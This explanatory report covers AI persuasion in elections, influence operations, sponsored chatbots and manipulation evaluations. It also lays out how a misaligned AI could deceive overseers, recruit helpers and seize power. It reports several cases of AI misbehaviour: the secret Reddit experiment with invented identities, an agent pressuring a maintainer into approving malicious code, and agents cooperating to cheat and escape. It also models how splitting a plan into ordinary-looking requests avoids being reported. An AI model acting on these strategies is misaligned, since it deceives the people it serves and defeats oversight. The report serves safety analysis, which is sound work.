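A more persuasive model wouldn't solve this problem, because most people never read its arguments. The campaign would need a better first message, or a channel that voters don't already find annoying. A woman in Ohio told NPR she received up to five political texts a day. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, said AI was not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

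### Covert campaigns

Foreign governments and commercial interests can also use AI to run fake social media accounts. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In its first report, OpenAI rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, so none had gained a real audience. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because no one else was replying.

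We can learn little from these failures about how the posts would have affected people who read them attentively. OpenAI also reported only the operations it discovered, and it might never detect one that ran privately on an open model. The five operations used models from early 2024 or before, so the evidence is old for this field.

Tadepalli gives a more recent example from the Midas Project, an organisation that found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against American restrictions on chip exports. He doubts that a stranger's one-line post has ever changed anybody's mind on the subject. He is probably right about a single post, but hundreds of accounts might make an opinion look more common than it is, even if no reader finds the posts convincing. Nobody has measured whether these accounts had that effect.

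### The secret experiment on Reddit

The main exception to this record of failure is the University of Zurich's secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView, where accounts run by GPT-4o were better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. The forum gave the AI a willing audience, which campaigns and fake accounts mostly lack, so the result is little evidence of how well AI persuades people who would rather not talk. It does suggest that AI can be persuasive outside a laboratory when people are willing to listen, even if they aren't paid to.

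The experiment was also a serious breach of research ethics. Study participants can normally consent and withdraw, but these users could do neither. They had invited arguments from other people and instead received AI-generated ones based on invented personal experiences. Besides the rape victim and trauma counsellor, the AI posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. By the definitions of El-Sayed and colleagues, this was deception, and it caused process harm even to users whose opinions improved.

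The researchers dropped the study after the public backlash and did not publish it in a journal, so the 98th-percentile result has had much less scrutiny than the results of the policy contests. The result also doesn't show how much of the success came from the lies. Finding out would require comparing the same model with and without a false identity, which no ethics committee should approve on unsuspecting people. Linch argues that the deceit makes the experiment more realistic, since anyone who used AI for illegitimate persuasion would probably deceive people too.

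### When users start the conversation

The companies that run AI assistants already have people's attention, while campaigns have to seek it. More than a billion people use these assistants, and users start the conversations themselves.

Some of those conversations are about elections. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered American voters, 15% of whom planned to get political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan this. Many more voters were likely to see AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. The pollsters recruited people online and by text message, so the poll may overstate how many voters use chatbots.

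Of a million voters, 15% would be 150,000 people, about 59 times as many as had long conversations in the texting example. If a slanted assistant shifted each of them by only one point, the average across the million would move by 0.15 points, nearly five times as much as in that example. An assistant with little persuasive skill could therefore have a larger effect than a highly persuasive chatbot that most people ignored.

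The subject rarely came up in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, which suggests that even one point may be hard to achieve with hidden arguments. An assistant that answers a direct question about a candidate has a much better opportunity to persuade.

None of this evidence shows that a company has deliberately slanted its assistant to win votes, but slants can arise unintentionally. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the right-wing candidate in all three countries. In their commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai warn that AI can exploit imbalances in the information models have learned and spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when instructed to be truthful.

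Political parties can also influence what assistants tell people without help from AI companies. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that found chatbots presented the Republican economic message more coherently than the Democratic one. The study concluded that models are more likely to repeat a message clearly if a party has presented it consistently in campaign material, official records and the press. Parties have always tried to repeat their messages to journalists and voters, and influencing chatbots is now another reason to do so.

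Chatbots can also help voters. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation could use a chatbot that explained where the parties stood on the issues they cared about. Macdonald reports large effects on what participants knew.

### Steering shoppers

The clearest evidence of what a slanted assistant can do comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a Kindle book to receive after the study. They browsed a real catalogue through either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so about 20% of people would have chosen one by chance.

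Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of those guesses that were right, scoring people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The search engine put them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| The chatbot put them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
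| The chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The chatbot did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The labels and the warning may not have helped, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but sponsored books still got about twice their fair share.

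These effects are far larger than those of the hidden political arguments in the eight-week experiment. That makes sense, because changing which book someone picks is much easier than changing how they vote. The shoppers had asked for a recommendation and had no settled view of most of the books. The researchers had also picked the sponsored books at random, so on average those books were no worse than the others.

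The stakes were also low. When the researchers offered $1 instead of the book, 61% to 70% of people in each group took the money. People the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else, so the chatbot changed which book they picked without making them value it less. After learning about the sponsorship, about another 5% of people in the three persuasion groups gave up their book for the dollar, but most who had wanted to keep it still did.

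Companies have a strong incentive to sell this kind of influence, because AI models are expensive to run and advertisers will pay for recommendations. Salvi and colleagues cite figures suggesting that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products, and note that major companies have begun experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations. Search engines already sell recommendations openly, but people in this experiment found a recommendation in conversation much harder to ignore than a high place in a list.

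### Whether missing effects mean weak persuasion

Linch rates AI below the median professional at real-world persuasion, even though it beats professionals in experiments. This is largely because AI has had no visible effects, and he would expect some from an AI as good as a professional at everything a persuader does. He is moderately uncertain, but he gives more weight to his overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments.

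Whether that inference is right depends partly on what counts as persuasive skill. If it means changing a listener's mind, then the experiments measure it directly and AI is very good at it. But a canvasser also has to keep people from closing the door, and Tadepalli thinks AI hasn't mastered this part of the job. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the hard one. On their view, the missing effects reflect a real weakness in AI, not just a lack of opportunity.

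Others reply that we may not have looked hard enough or long enough. In 2016 the Trump campaign appeared to be neglecting data, and the public learned only later how heavily it had relied on digital advertising and voters' social media data. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) warned that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might also emerge only afterwards. Companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients prefer to keep quiet about it. Still, evidence that a campaign secretly used AI would not show that it changed any votes.

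The lack of reported effects is better evidence against large effects than small ones. The polls missed by about four points in key races, more than 100 times the 0.03-point shift in the texting example. An effect that small could have occurred in every state without anyone noticing. A persuader that could move millions of unwilling voters by ten points would be much harder to miss, and the midterms are decent evidence that no campaign had one.

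The midterms are weaker evidence about future systems. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI could influence someone's close allies, constituents and social media as well as talking to the person directly. Such a system could have influence even if nobody answered its text messages. But according to Huxiu's summary of the *Science* feature, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that new communication technologies have repeatedly caused similar alarm, and that many of the fears proved exaggerated.

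### Who gains if persuasion becomes cheap

When Hackenburg and colleagues announced the results of their contests, they wrote, in a passage Clark quotes, that the remaining question was "how, where, and on whose behalf" people would use AI's ability to persuade. Cheap persuasion could help small groups that can't afford many staff, rich groups that can pay to reach more people, or the companies that supply the AI.

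AI saves small groups the most labour. A candidate with a handful of volunteers can now answer thousands of voters at once, in any language, which only large campaigns could do before. But a small group still has to pay to reach people, and AI has reduced that cost much less than the labour. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

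Suppose a rich group has $1 million, a small one has $100,000, and these costs per persuaded voter stay the same however much they spend. By traditional methods, the rich group persuades 10,000 voters and the small group 1,000. With AI, the rich group persuades between about 13,300 and 20,800, and the small group between about 1,330 and 2,080. The rich group still persuades ten times as many people, and its lead grows from 9,000 voters to about 12,000 or more. AI would narrow the gap only if the small group used it more skilfully, or if spending more no longer got a group more attention.

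A lead in adopting AI doesn't guarantee an advantage either. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (October 2025) predicted that one party would use AI much more than the other, and said this could give it a systematic advantage if AI delivered even part of its promise. The first prediction came true for advertising, but the party that used AI more lost badly. If the other party catches up, much of their chatbots' effect may cancel out.

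AI suppliers have the most to gain, because they don't need to buy attention and no opponent can reply inside their product. Voters may see ads from both parties, but when they ask an assistant about a candidate, they get one answer from one company. Chen and colleagues are more worried about outsiders. They warn that malicious actors could run mass persuasion campaigns if they gained control of assistants that people rely on. A government might get similar control by pressuring a supplier, without having to break into its systems.

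Competition between suppliers could limit this power. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which warnings of bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. In the journal version, people who read the stronger warning were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A company with a reputation for slanted answers might therefore lose users to its rivals, if users notice the slant. But when the book-selling chatbot tried to hide what it was doing, only about 15% of shoppers reported any bias.

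## An AI with hidden aims that can act only by influencing people

A misaligned AI, whose aims differ from those its developers and users intend, might persuade people for its own purposes rather than those of the company or campaign using it. In the purest case, the AI can only exchange messages with people and can't operate equipment, spend money or run programs. If even this AI could gain power, keeping AI away from machinery and the internet wouldn't be enough to make it safe.

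### The scenario and its assumptions

Suppose a company's staff use an AI adviser that can read their messages and reply. Training has accidentally given it the aim of keeping itself running somewhere its developers can't switch it off. On its advice, one employee renews a contract for computing power, another approves a bigger storage budget, and a manager postpones an audit to deal with something more urgent. The advice looks sensible each time and the adviser has a good record. None of them knows that the steps together serve the AI's aim.

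| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The AI conceals its aim | It has a lasting aim, understands that its developers would remove that aim if they knew of it, and can hide it from their tests |
| It can only communicate | Its developers have closed every other channel but can't reliably spot manipulation in its messages |
| People come to trust it | It gives good advice for long enough that they stop checking |
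| It makes requests that each look ordinary | The plan divides into harmless-looking parts, and nobody sees enough of them to recognise it |
| People carry out the requests | The people it talks to have the necessary access, and nobody raises the alarm in time |
| The AI gains something lasting | People can't easily undo what they did once they find out |

The scenario requires all six assumptions to hold. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the scenario would have a 12% chance (0.7⁶), and at 90% each it would have a 53% chance. People who disagree only slightly about each assumption can therefore disagree a lot about the overall probability. These figures cover only one plan, and an AI that failed without anyone noticing could try another.

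To test the assumption that an AI can conceal its aims, researchers give models covert goals and observe what they do. The rest of the scenario assumes a hidden aim and is about what the AI could achieve with it.

### The AI-box experiments

People worried that an AI could talk its way out of confinement long before there were chatbots capable of trying. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Vinge thought the prisoner, given years of subjective time, would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

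A common reply was that the masters could just say no. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, began testing this reply with a role-playing game. One person plays an AI that its developers have sealed in a "box", with a text link as its only connection to the world. The other plays the gatekeeper, who alone decides whether to release it. The main rules are:

- The two players chat for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper must stay engaged throughout.
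- The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world.
- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and stepping out of character.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count.
- The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has supplied one.
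- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the second game. The first two games had only the secrecy rule and the minimum time, though he said he had kept to the AI player's restrictions in both. He wanted secrecy because people who learned how he had won would say it wouldn't have worked on them. At that time he would play only against people who wanted to confine advanced AI in this way and couldn't imagine it persuading them.

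Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both let him out. *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes three more games, which he played after people began offering to stake thousands of dollars. These gatekeepers struck him as curious rather than truly convinced that no AI could persuade them. He won one game, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

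The best-documented later player is known online as Tuxedage. The title *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (Tuxedage, 2013) is slightly misleading, because Tuxedage won one of the two games as the gatekeeper. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* (Tuxedage, 2013) reports that Tuxedage lost two more games as the AI. The overall record it gives, three wins and three losses, also combines the two roles. In a more recent game, described in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024), a gatekeeper who had been certain of winning gave in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours.

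| Person playing the AI | Games won | Games lost | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 0 | $10 and $20 |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 1 | 2 | Much higher, after offers of thousands of dollars |
| Tuxedage, to September 2013 | 1 | 3 | In the last two games, $300 to play and $750 for a win |
| Ra, 2024 | 1 | 0 | None |

### What a few secret games can show

The AI player won five of these ten games, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often gatekeepers give in, because players choose whether to report a game and a gatekeeper's win is less interesting to report. One reader of Datawitch's account, who had won as gatekeeper, wondered how many others had also won and never mentioned it. Tuxedage believed that many games had taken place and that the AI player had rarely won.

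Secrecy also hides why gatekeepers gave in. Some may have done so to make the public take the dangers of AI more seriously. Other people read the logs of some of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This makes cheating less likely, but a gatekeeper can follow the rules without trying very hard.

Money seems to have made gatekeepers try harder. Yudkowsky lost only at high stakes, and the only gatekeeper who released him in those games later wrote that he had deliberately ignored the money. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win, and he still supported confining AI. Another reader of Datawitch's account offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could persuade him to let them out, and predicted that nobody would accept.

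Tuxedage's forecasts are another reason for caution. Before the two lost games, Tuxedage put the chances of winning at 90% and 85%. If those forecasts had been right, the chance of losing both would have been 1.5%. Tuxedage made the 90% forecast before agreeing to a rule change that favoured the gatekeeper. But the gatekeepers, who had put their own chances of losing at 2% and under 1%, both thought afterwards that they had come close to losing.

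The games also differ from the real situation in ways that could make them overstate or understate the risk. A gatekeeper in the game knows that nothing will happen if the AI gets out, which makes giving in much easier. But the AI player is a human who usually has only a few hours, whereas a real AI might be far more capable and talk to its gatekeepers every working day. Nobody knows how these differences balance, so the games don't provide a usable estimate of how likely a real AI would be to persuade its gatekeepers to let it out.

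Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do count against one argument, that an AI couldn't persuade someone because that person can't imagine what it would say. Several people reasoned this way and then lost. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes mentions the games as one sign of what very persuasive humans can do, but warns that the set-up may have allowed methods that wouldn't work elsewhere.

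### From escaping a box to gaining power

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six abilities that could help an AI gain power: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. An AI that excelled at social manipulation could persuade its gatekeepers to release it, recruit human supporters, and persuade governments and organisations to do what suited it. In Bostrom's account of a takeover, the AI appears cooperative while it is weak and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it.

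Release matters less in this wider account because developers have already connected chatbots to the internet and to hundreds of millions of people. An AI in that position could start recruiting people without escaping first.

AI agents have already tried to pressure a human gatekeeper without being told to. In the most serious case in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent used invented online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into approving malicious code. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, stresses that nobody had told it to deceive people. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report, which found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two hacking tests in late July 2026. All of them failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

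The agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. They seem to have been pursuing the goal of the test, so the incident isn't evidence of a hidden aim. But it suggests that an agent may treat a person whose approval it needs as another obstacle.

### An adviser's downfall and a dictator's rise

Two recent scenarios describe different ways an AI could use people. In one, a politician's AI uses misleading reports and emails to turn the politician against a trusted adviser. The AI first earns the politician's trust by being right. It warns about an infrastructure bill, the politician ignores the warning, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then spends hours helping to limit the political damage. By the time it suggests that the adviser is disloyal, the politician takes its warnings seriously.

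The politician does nothing bizarre, since leaders regularly dismiss advisers. The AI needs to create only one false belief, on a subject people often get wrong. It also gains little, because only one sceptic has left one office. To gain much power, it would have to influence many such decisions without anyone noticing the pattern. The scenario assumes that AI outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and speeds up AI research a hundredfold, that different AI systems work together, and that nobody has taken special precautions.

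In *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the AI instead finds ambitious people and helps them take over a country. The essay argues that if Lenin or Hitler could do it, a superintelligent AI could help someone else do it. Such rulers could order people to build weapons and infrastructure, and the AI could use this power to build whatever it needed to become independent of humans. The AI could support many candidates at once and give more help to those who made progress. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did for years.

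This version needs much less deception. An ambitious person may know that an AI is helping them and welcome it, because the help is real. They would only have to be wrong about what the AI would do afterwards. Binder regards such honest appeals to self-interest as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, and expects even that bound to be well above human ability once models are intelligent enough.

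The historical argument is weaker than it looks because history books mostly cover the few who succeeded, and most people with similar ambitions failed. If each candidate had a 1 in 1,000 chance, supporting 100 of them would give the AI about a 10% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and any of them might expose it. A candidate who became dictator might also switch the AI off once it was no longer needed, so it would have to remain useful or make itself hard to remove.

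A reader of the essay suggested a more modest version, in which a likeable AI that isn't especially clever attracts several skilled people and gets them to work together. They might cooperate because they all trust the AI, even if they would never have trusted one another. The reader also had the impression that people with the most useful skills, such as engineers and security experts, were less likely than others to become attached to an AI. If so, the people who are easiest to influence may not have the access or skills that the AI needs.

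### Finding a helper before somebody reports it

An AI looking for helpers takes a risk each time it asks. Suppose it approaches people one at a time. Each person helps with a probability of 0.1%, reports it with a probability of 1%, and otherwise ignores it. A single report is enough to stop it. Let *h* be the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it. The first person either helps, reports it or leaves it where it started, so:

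*h* = 0.001 + 0.989*h*

*h* = 0.001 / 0.011 = 0.09

The AI has about a 9% chance of finding someone who helps before anyone reports it, and one or the other happens after 91 approaches on average. The general formula for this chance is *p* / (*p* + *r*), where *p* is the probability that a person helps and *r* is the probability that they report the AI.

The formula doesn't include the number of people the AI can reach, so having many users doesn't help an AI that has to ask openly and gets caught at the first report. If one user in 100,000 would help and 1% would report it, a large service would have thousands of willing helpers, but the AI would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one before someone reported it.

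The AI can greatly improve its chances by gaining people's trust and choosing carefully whom to approach, because both raise the ratio of helping to reporting. The probabilities of helping and reporting in this table are invented to illustrate the effect. The last column gives the chance of finding three helpers before the first report, which is the cube of the chance of finding one.

| Situation | Helps | Reports | One helper first | Three helpers first |
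|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI openly asks strangers | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 0.08% |
| It does the same, but developers act on only one report in ten | 0.1% | 0.1% that leads to action | 50% | 12.5% |
| It asks people who trust it | 1% | 0.5% | 67% | 30% |
| It chooses people who have a reason to agree | 5% | 1% | 83% | 58% |
| It makes a request that looks like normal work | 50% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

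The last row shows why an AI could succeed with persuasive ability far short of mind control. Half the people in that row refuse, but the AI still succeeds because almost nobody sees anything worth reporting. An AI that could divide its plan into ordinary requests would need much less persuasive skill than one that had to win people over to the plan itself.

The AI's chance of finding helpers also depends heavily on whether people who refuse its request report it. In the last row, if everyone who refused also reported the request, the chance of finding one helper would fall from 99.8% to 50%, and the chance of finding three would fall to 12.5%.

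The calculation leaves out several things that matter. An AI that approached 1,000 strangers at once would have a 63% chance of finding at least one helper (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but it should also expect about ten reports. It would succeed only if the helper finished the job before anyone acted on those reports. The AI might also misjudge people and approach someone who seems disloyal but reports it immediately.

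Finally, the AI has to decide whether to try at all. An attempt would have a 9% chance of success, and a failed one would almost certainly be discovered. An AI that expected to remain in use for years might therefore do better to wait, but it would have less to lose if it expected its developers to replace it next week.

### Whether the problem is really deference

Some critics accept that a powerful AI might mislead a politician but object to calling this persuasion. Human experts also give slanted advice, for example by exaggerating the threats their own field studies, and democracies have survived it. These critics see a different danger, that leaders will come to defer to AI on every question because it is so competent, regardless of how persuasive it is.

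The comparison with human experts is only partly reassuring. A human adviser usually influences one leader, who also hears from other people and can think about the adviser's motives. An AI could advise many leaders at once, summarise what they read and do much of the thinking they would need to judge the AI. One critic agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to a sufficiently capable AI on everything.

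By this report's definition, an AI that exploits someone's deference to change what they do is persuading them. If its success depends on their not knowing its aim, it is also manipulating them. But the critics are right that contests between strangers don't measure how readily a leader defers to a trusted system, and that making an AI worse at argument might do little to reduce the danger.

### Whether rivals and institutions would stop it

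*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a debate with a friend who thought that power works like an efficient market, so if there were an easy way to seize it, somebody would already have done so. The friend also argued that people notice strange events and push back, whereas a computer can be hacked suddenly. The essay replies that revolutions have happened anyway, often in unstable times, and that AI itself could cause instability by putting many people out of work.

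Institutions probably stop many attempts. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, but only about 8% for routes led only by the head of an AI company. The second figure is lower mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These are mostly gut estimates, and they assume that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, so they don't measure the risk from a misaligned AI.

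The reasoning still partly applies. An AI backing an ambitious outsider would face opposition from everyone who stood to lose, much as a company would. But a government can't react to something it hasn't noticed, and most of the risk in nonplus's estimates involves a head of government, who commands many of the institutions that would have to react. An AI that quietly influenced such a leader would face less resistance than one that tried to replace them.

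### Whether other AI systems would expose the lie

If a leader doubted one AI, they could ask another. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different question-answering systems and showing people an answer only when all of them agreed. This should catch many lies if the systems have different aims and have access to the relevant evidence.

Both conditions could fail. The AI that manages a leader's documents may be the only one that has read them all. AI systems might also cooperate, even with different aims, if each expected to gain. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes agents at OpenAI that coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and obtain resources. That is evidence of cooperation between agents at one company, but for rival companies' systems to conspire against their users would be a bigger step.

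Even when a second AI exposes a lie, the leader has to decide which system to believe. Some leaders would stop trusting both, but they might then fall behind competitors who kept using them. Others would dismiss the warning as one argument among many. Competition between AI systems is therefore an obstacle to the scenario, especially for an AI that has to lie often, but only if someone believes the honest system.

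### What an AI gains if it still needs people

Another reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a highly persuasive AI would do with its power if it still needed humans to run the world, for example to operate power stations and make computer chips. The reader wondered how this would differ from a CEO persuading everyone to live by the CEO's values.

Someone replied that the AI would convince people that AI was safe, encourage them to build robots that could run everything, and then take over. Until the last step, people would have trouble distinguishing this from a world in which developers really had made AI safe.

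The reply answers the objection only if the AI can hide its aim until the robots are ready, which might take years. In that time, the people who keep it running could discover the aim and withdraw their help. But every human dictator has needed soldiers and engineers, and some kept power until they died. An AI that needed people could likewise do great harm, though it would be easier to stop than one that didn't.

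### Persuasion compared with other routes to takeover

Linch thinks superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to AI takeover. He says many people who work on AI safety treat it as one of many things to track, but he considers it one of the most important. He also thinks it could be catastrophic without a takeover, for instance if it left people with false beliefs while they were deciding how to handle superhuman AI.

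Persuasion will probably matter early, because people control nearly everything an AI might need until it has its own factories and robots. A hacker can copy files or shut down a network, but can't make a parliament pass a law or soldiers obey an order. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include changing what people take to be common knowledge, which matters a great deal when each person's choice depends on what others will do.

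The events of 2026 make an AI that can only send messages look less typical of the systems people are building. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents at OpenAI got loose within the company in May, quickly reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. An AI that can write and run programs may break into a computer rather than spend months winning over its administrator. Even *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* presents human helpers mainly as proof that a takeover is possible, and predicts that a superintelligent AI would find much quicker routes.

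Persuasion and hacking can also support each other, as when an agent needs a person to approve its code. So it may be more useful to ask how many takeover routes would fail without persuasion than how many include it. Making an AI less persuasive would prevent few takeovers if it could easily hack instead, but many if most routes required a person's cooperation at some point.

In 2021, Barnes thought the threat from persuasion as a problem distinct from alignment, such as companies or governments using persuasive AI that has no hidden aims, was perhaps a tenth the size of the general alignment risk. Her view seems much less alarming than Linch's, but she also suggested that about a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failures would involve large-scale persuasion, and that almost all would involve some deception.

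If the general alignment risk is 10 units, Barnes's figures make the distinct persuasion problem 1 more unit. Large-scale persuasion would also play a significant part in a quarter of the general risk, or 2.5 units. Together these make up 3.5 of the 11 units, about a third of the total. That is closer to Linch's view than a tenth is, although Barnes expected manipulation to be one of many tools once AI surpassed people at strategic planning.

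## Testing models for manipulation and limiting them before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can measure how often it tries to manipulate people (propensity) and how far its attempts change what they believe and do (efficacy). Efficacy tests need human volunteers, which makes them slow and expensive. Propensity tests need only transcripts, so developers would save time and money if propensity predicted efficacy. Google DeepMind ran a large experiment that measured both.

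### An experiment in three domains and three countries

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each participant considered a question about public policy, finance or health. The policy questions were about national issues, such as whether police should use live facial recognition. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky. In health, they compared two fictional food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

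Participants gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini. In every chat, Gemini had a covert goal, such as getting the person to put more money into the risky fund. In half of the chats, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other half, they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

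Participants then gave their view again and faced two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. First, they could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. Second, they could give up part of a bonus for a donation or a trial of their supplement, or stake an extra bonus on their investment strategy, knowing that they might double it or lose half. Afterwards the researchers told them that the charities, products and investments were fictional.

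The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the one the cards or Gemini favoured.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | Gemini with a covert goal | Gemini with a covert goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated some of the bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
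| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent some of the bonus on a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance. When instructed to manipulate, it multiplied people's odds of changing sides by 3.4 in finance, 2.1 in policy and 1.4 in health. Gemini also made people surer of what they already thought about the funds. Among people who had started on the favoured side or exactly in the middle, 17% of card readers moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The share was 42% with Gemini when it had no instructions to manipulate, and 49% when it did.

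The effects on behaviour were smaller. The increase in donations could be due to chance, though the share of people willing to sign a petition rose from 34% to about 40%. In health, neither kind of chat had a clear effect on what people did.

The health results may have differed because participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable there than in the other domains, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about medical subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. The researchers presented them as reviews from other users, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. Part of the difference between domains may come from the cards rather than from Gemini.

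Results also varied by country, with India differing from the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. A developer that tested a model only on British voters would learn little about its effect on Indian patients.

### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another AI check every reply in the policy chats for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. Gemini's replies contained at least one technique 30.3% of the time when it was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of the time without those instructions.

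Gemini used manipulative techniques in 8.8% of replies when it had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate. Each person received several replies, so the share of people who encountered a technique could be higher. If techniques appeared independently in each of five replies, 37% of people would encounter at least one (1 − 0.912⁵), compared with 84% when Gemini was instructed to manipulate (1 − 0.697⁵). Techniques probably cluster in certain conversations, so the actual shares would be lower.

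The instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but the share of people who changed sides on policy rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that some techniques backfire. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward Gemini's position, while people whose conversations included attacks on a group or doubts about other sources were more likely to. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not adjust for how many they tested. Resistance could also have led to the appeals, since a model may try guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments.

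Another likely reason is that most of the persuasion came from the rest of the conversation. Gemini could present facts and answer objections under either set of instructions, and those methods changed the most minds in the political experiments. The manipulative techniques may have added little to them.

The instructions to manipulate seemed to help in some cases. In health, they raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, and in finance, they made people surer of their existing choice. But the researchers counted techniques only in the policy chats, so they can't tell whether the techniques caused these effects. Propensity is therefore an unreliable guide to efficacy. It is still worth measuring because even failed manipulation does process harm.

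### Asking whether a model will try

A cheaper approach is to check whether a model agrees to persuade people of harmful things at all. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind built by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Researchers instruct the model to persuade a user of some statement. Another AI plays the user, and a third judges whether each message attempts to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions about cake to encouragement of kidnapping.

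Leading models refuse nearly every direct request for help with a crime, but many of them agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. Claude 4 Opus, among the most cautious, tried to persuade in around 30% of the cases on the worst topics. The developers had apparently trained their models to refuse direct requests for help but overlooked requests to persuade others.

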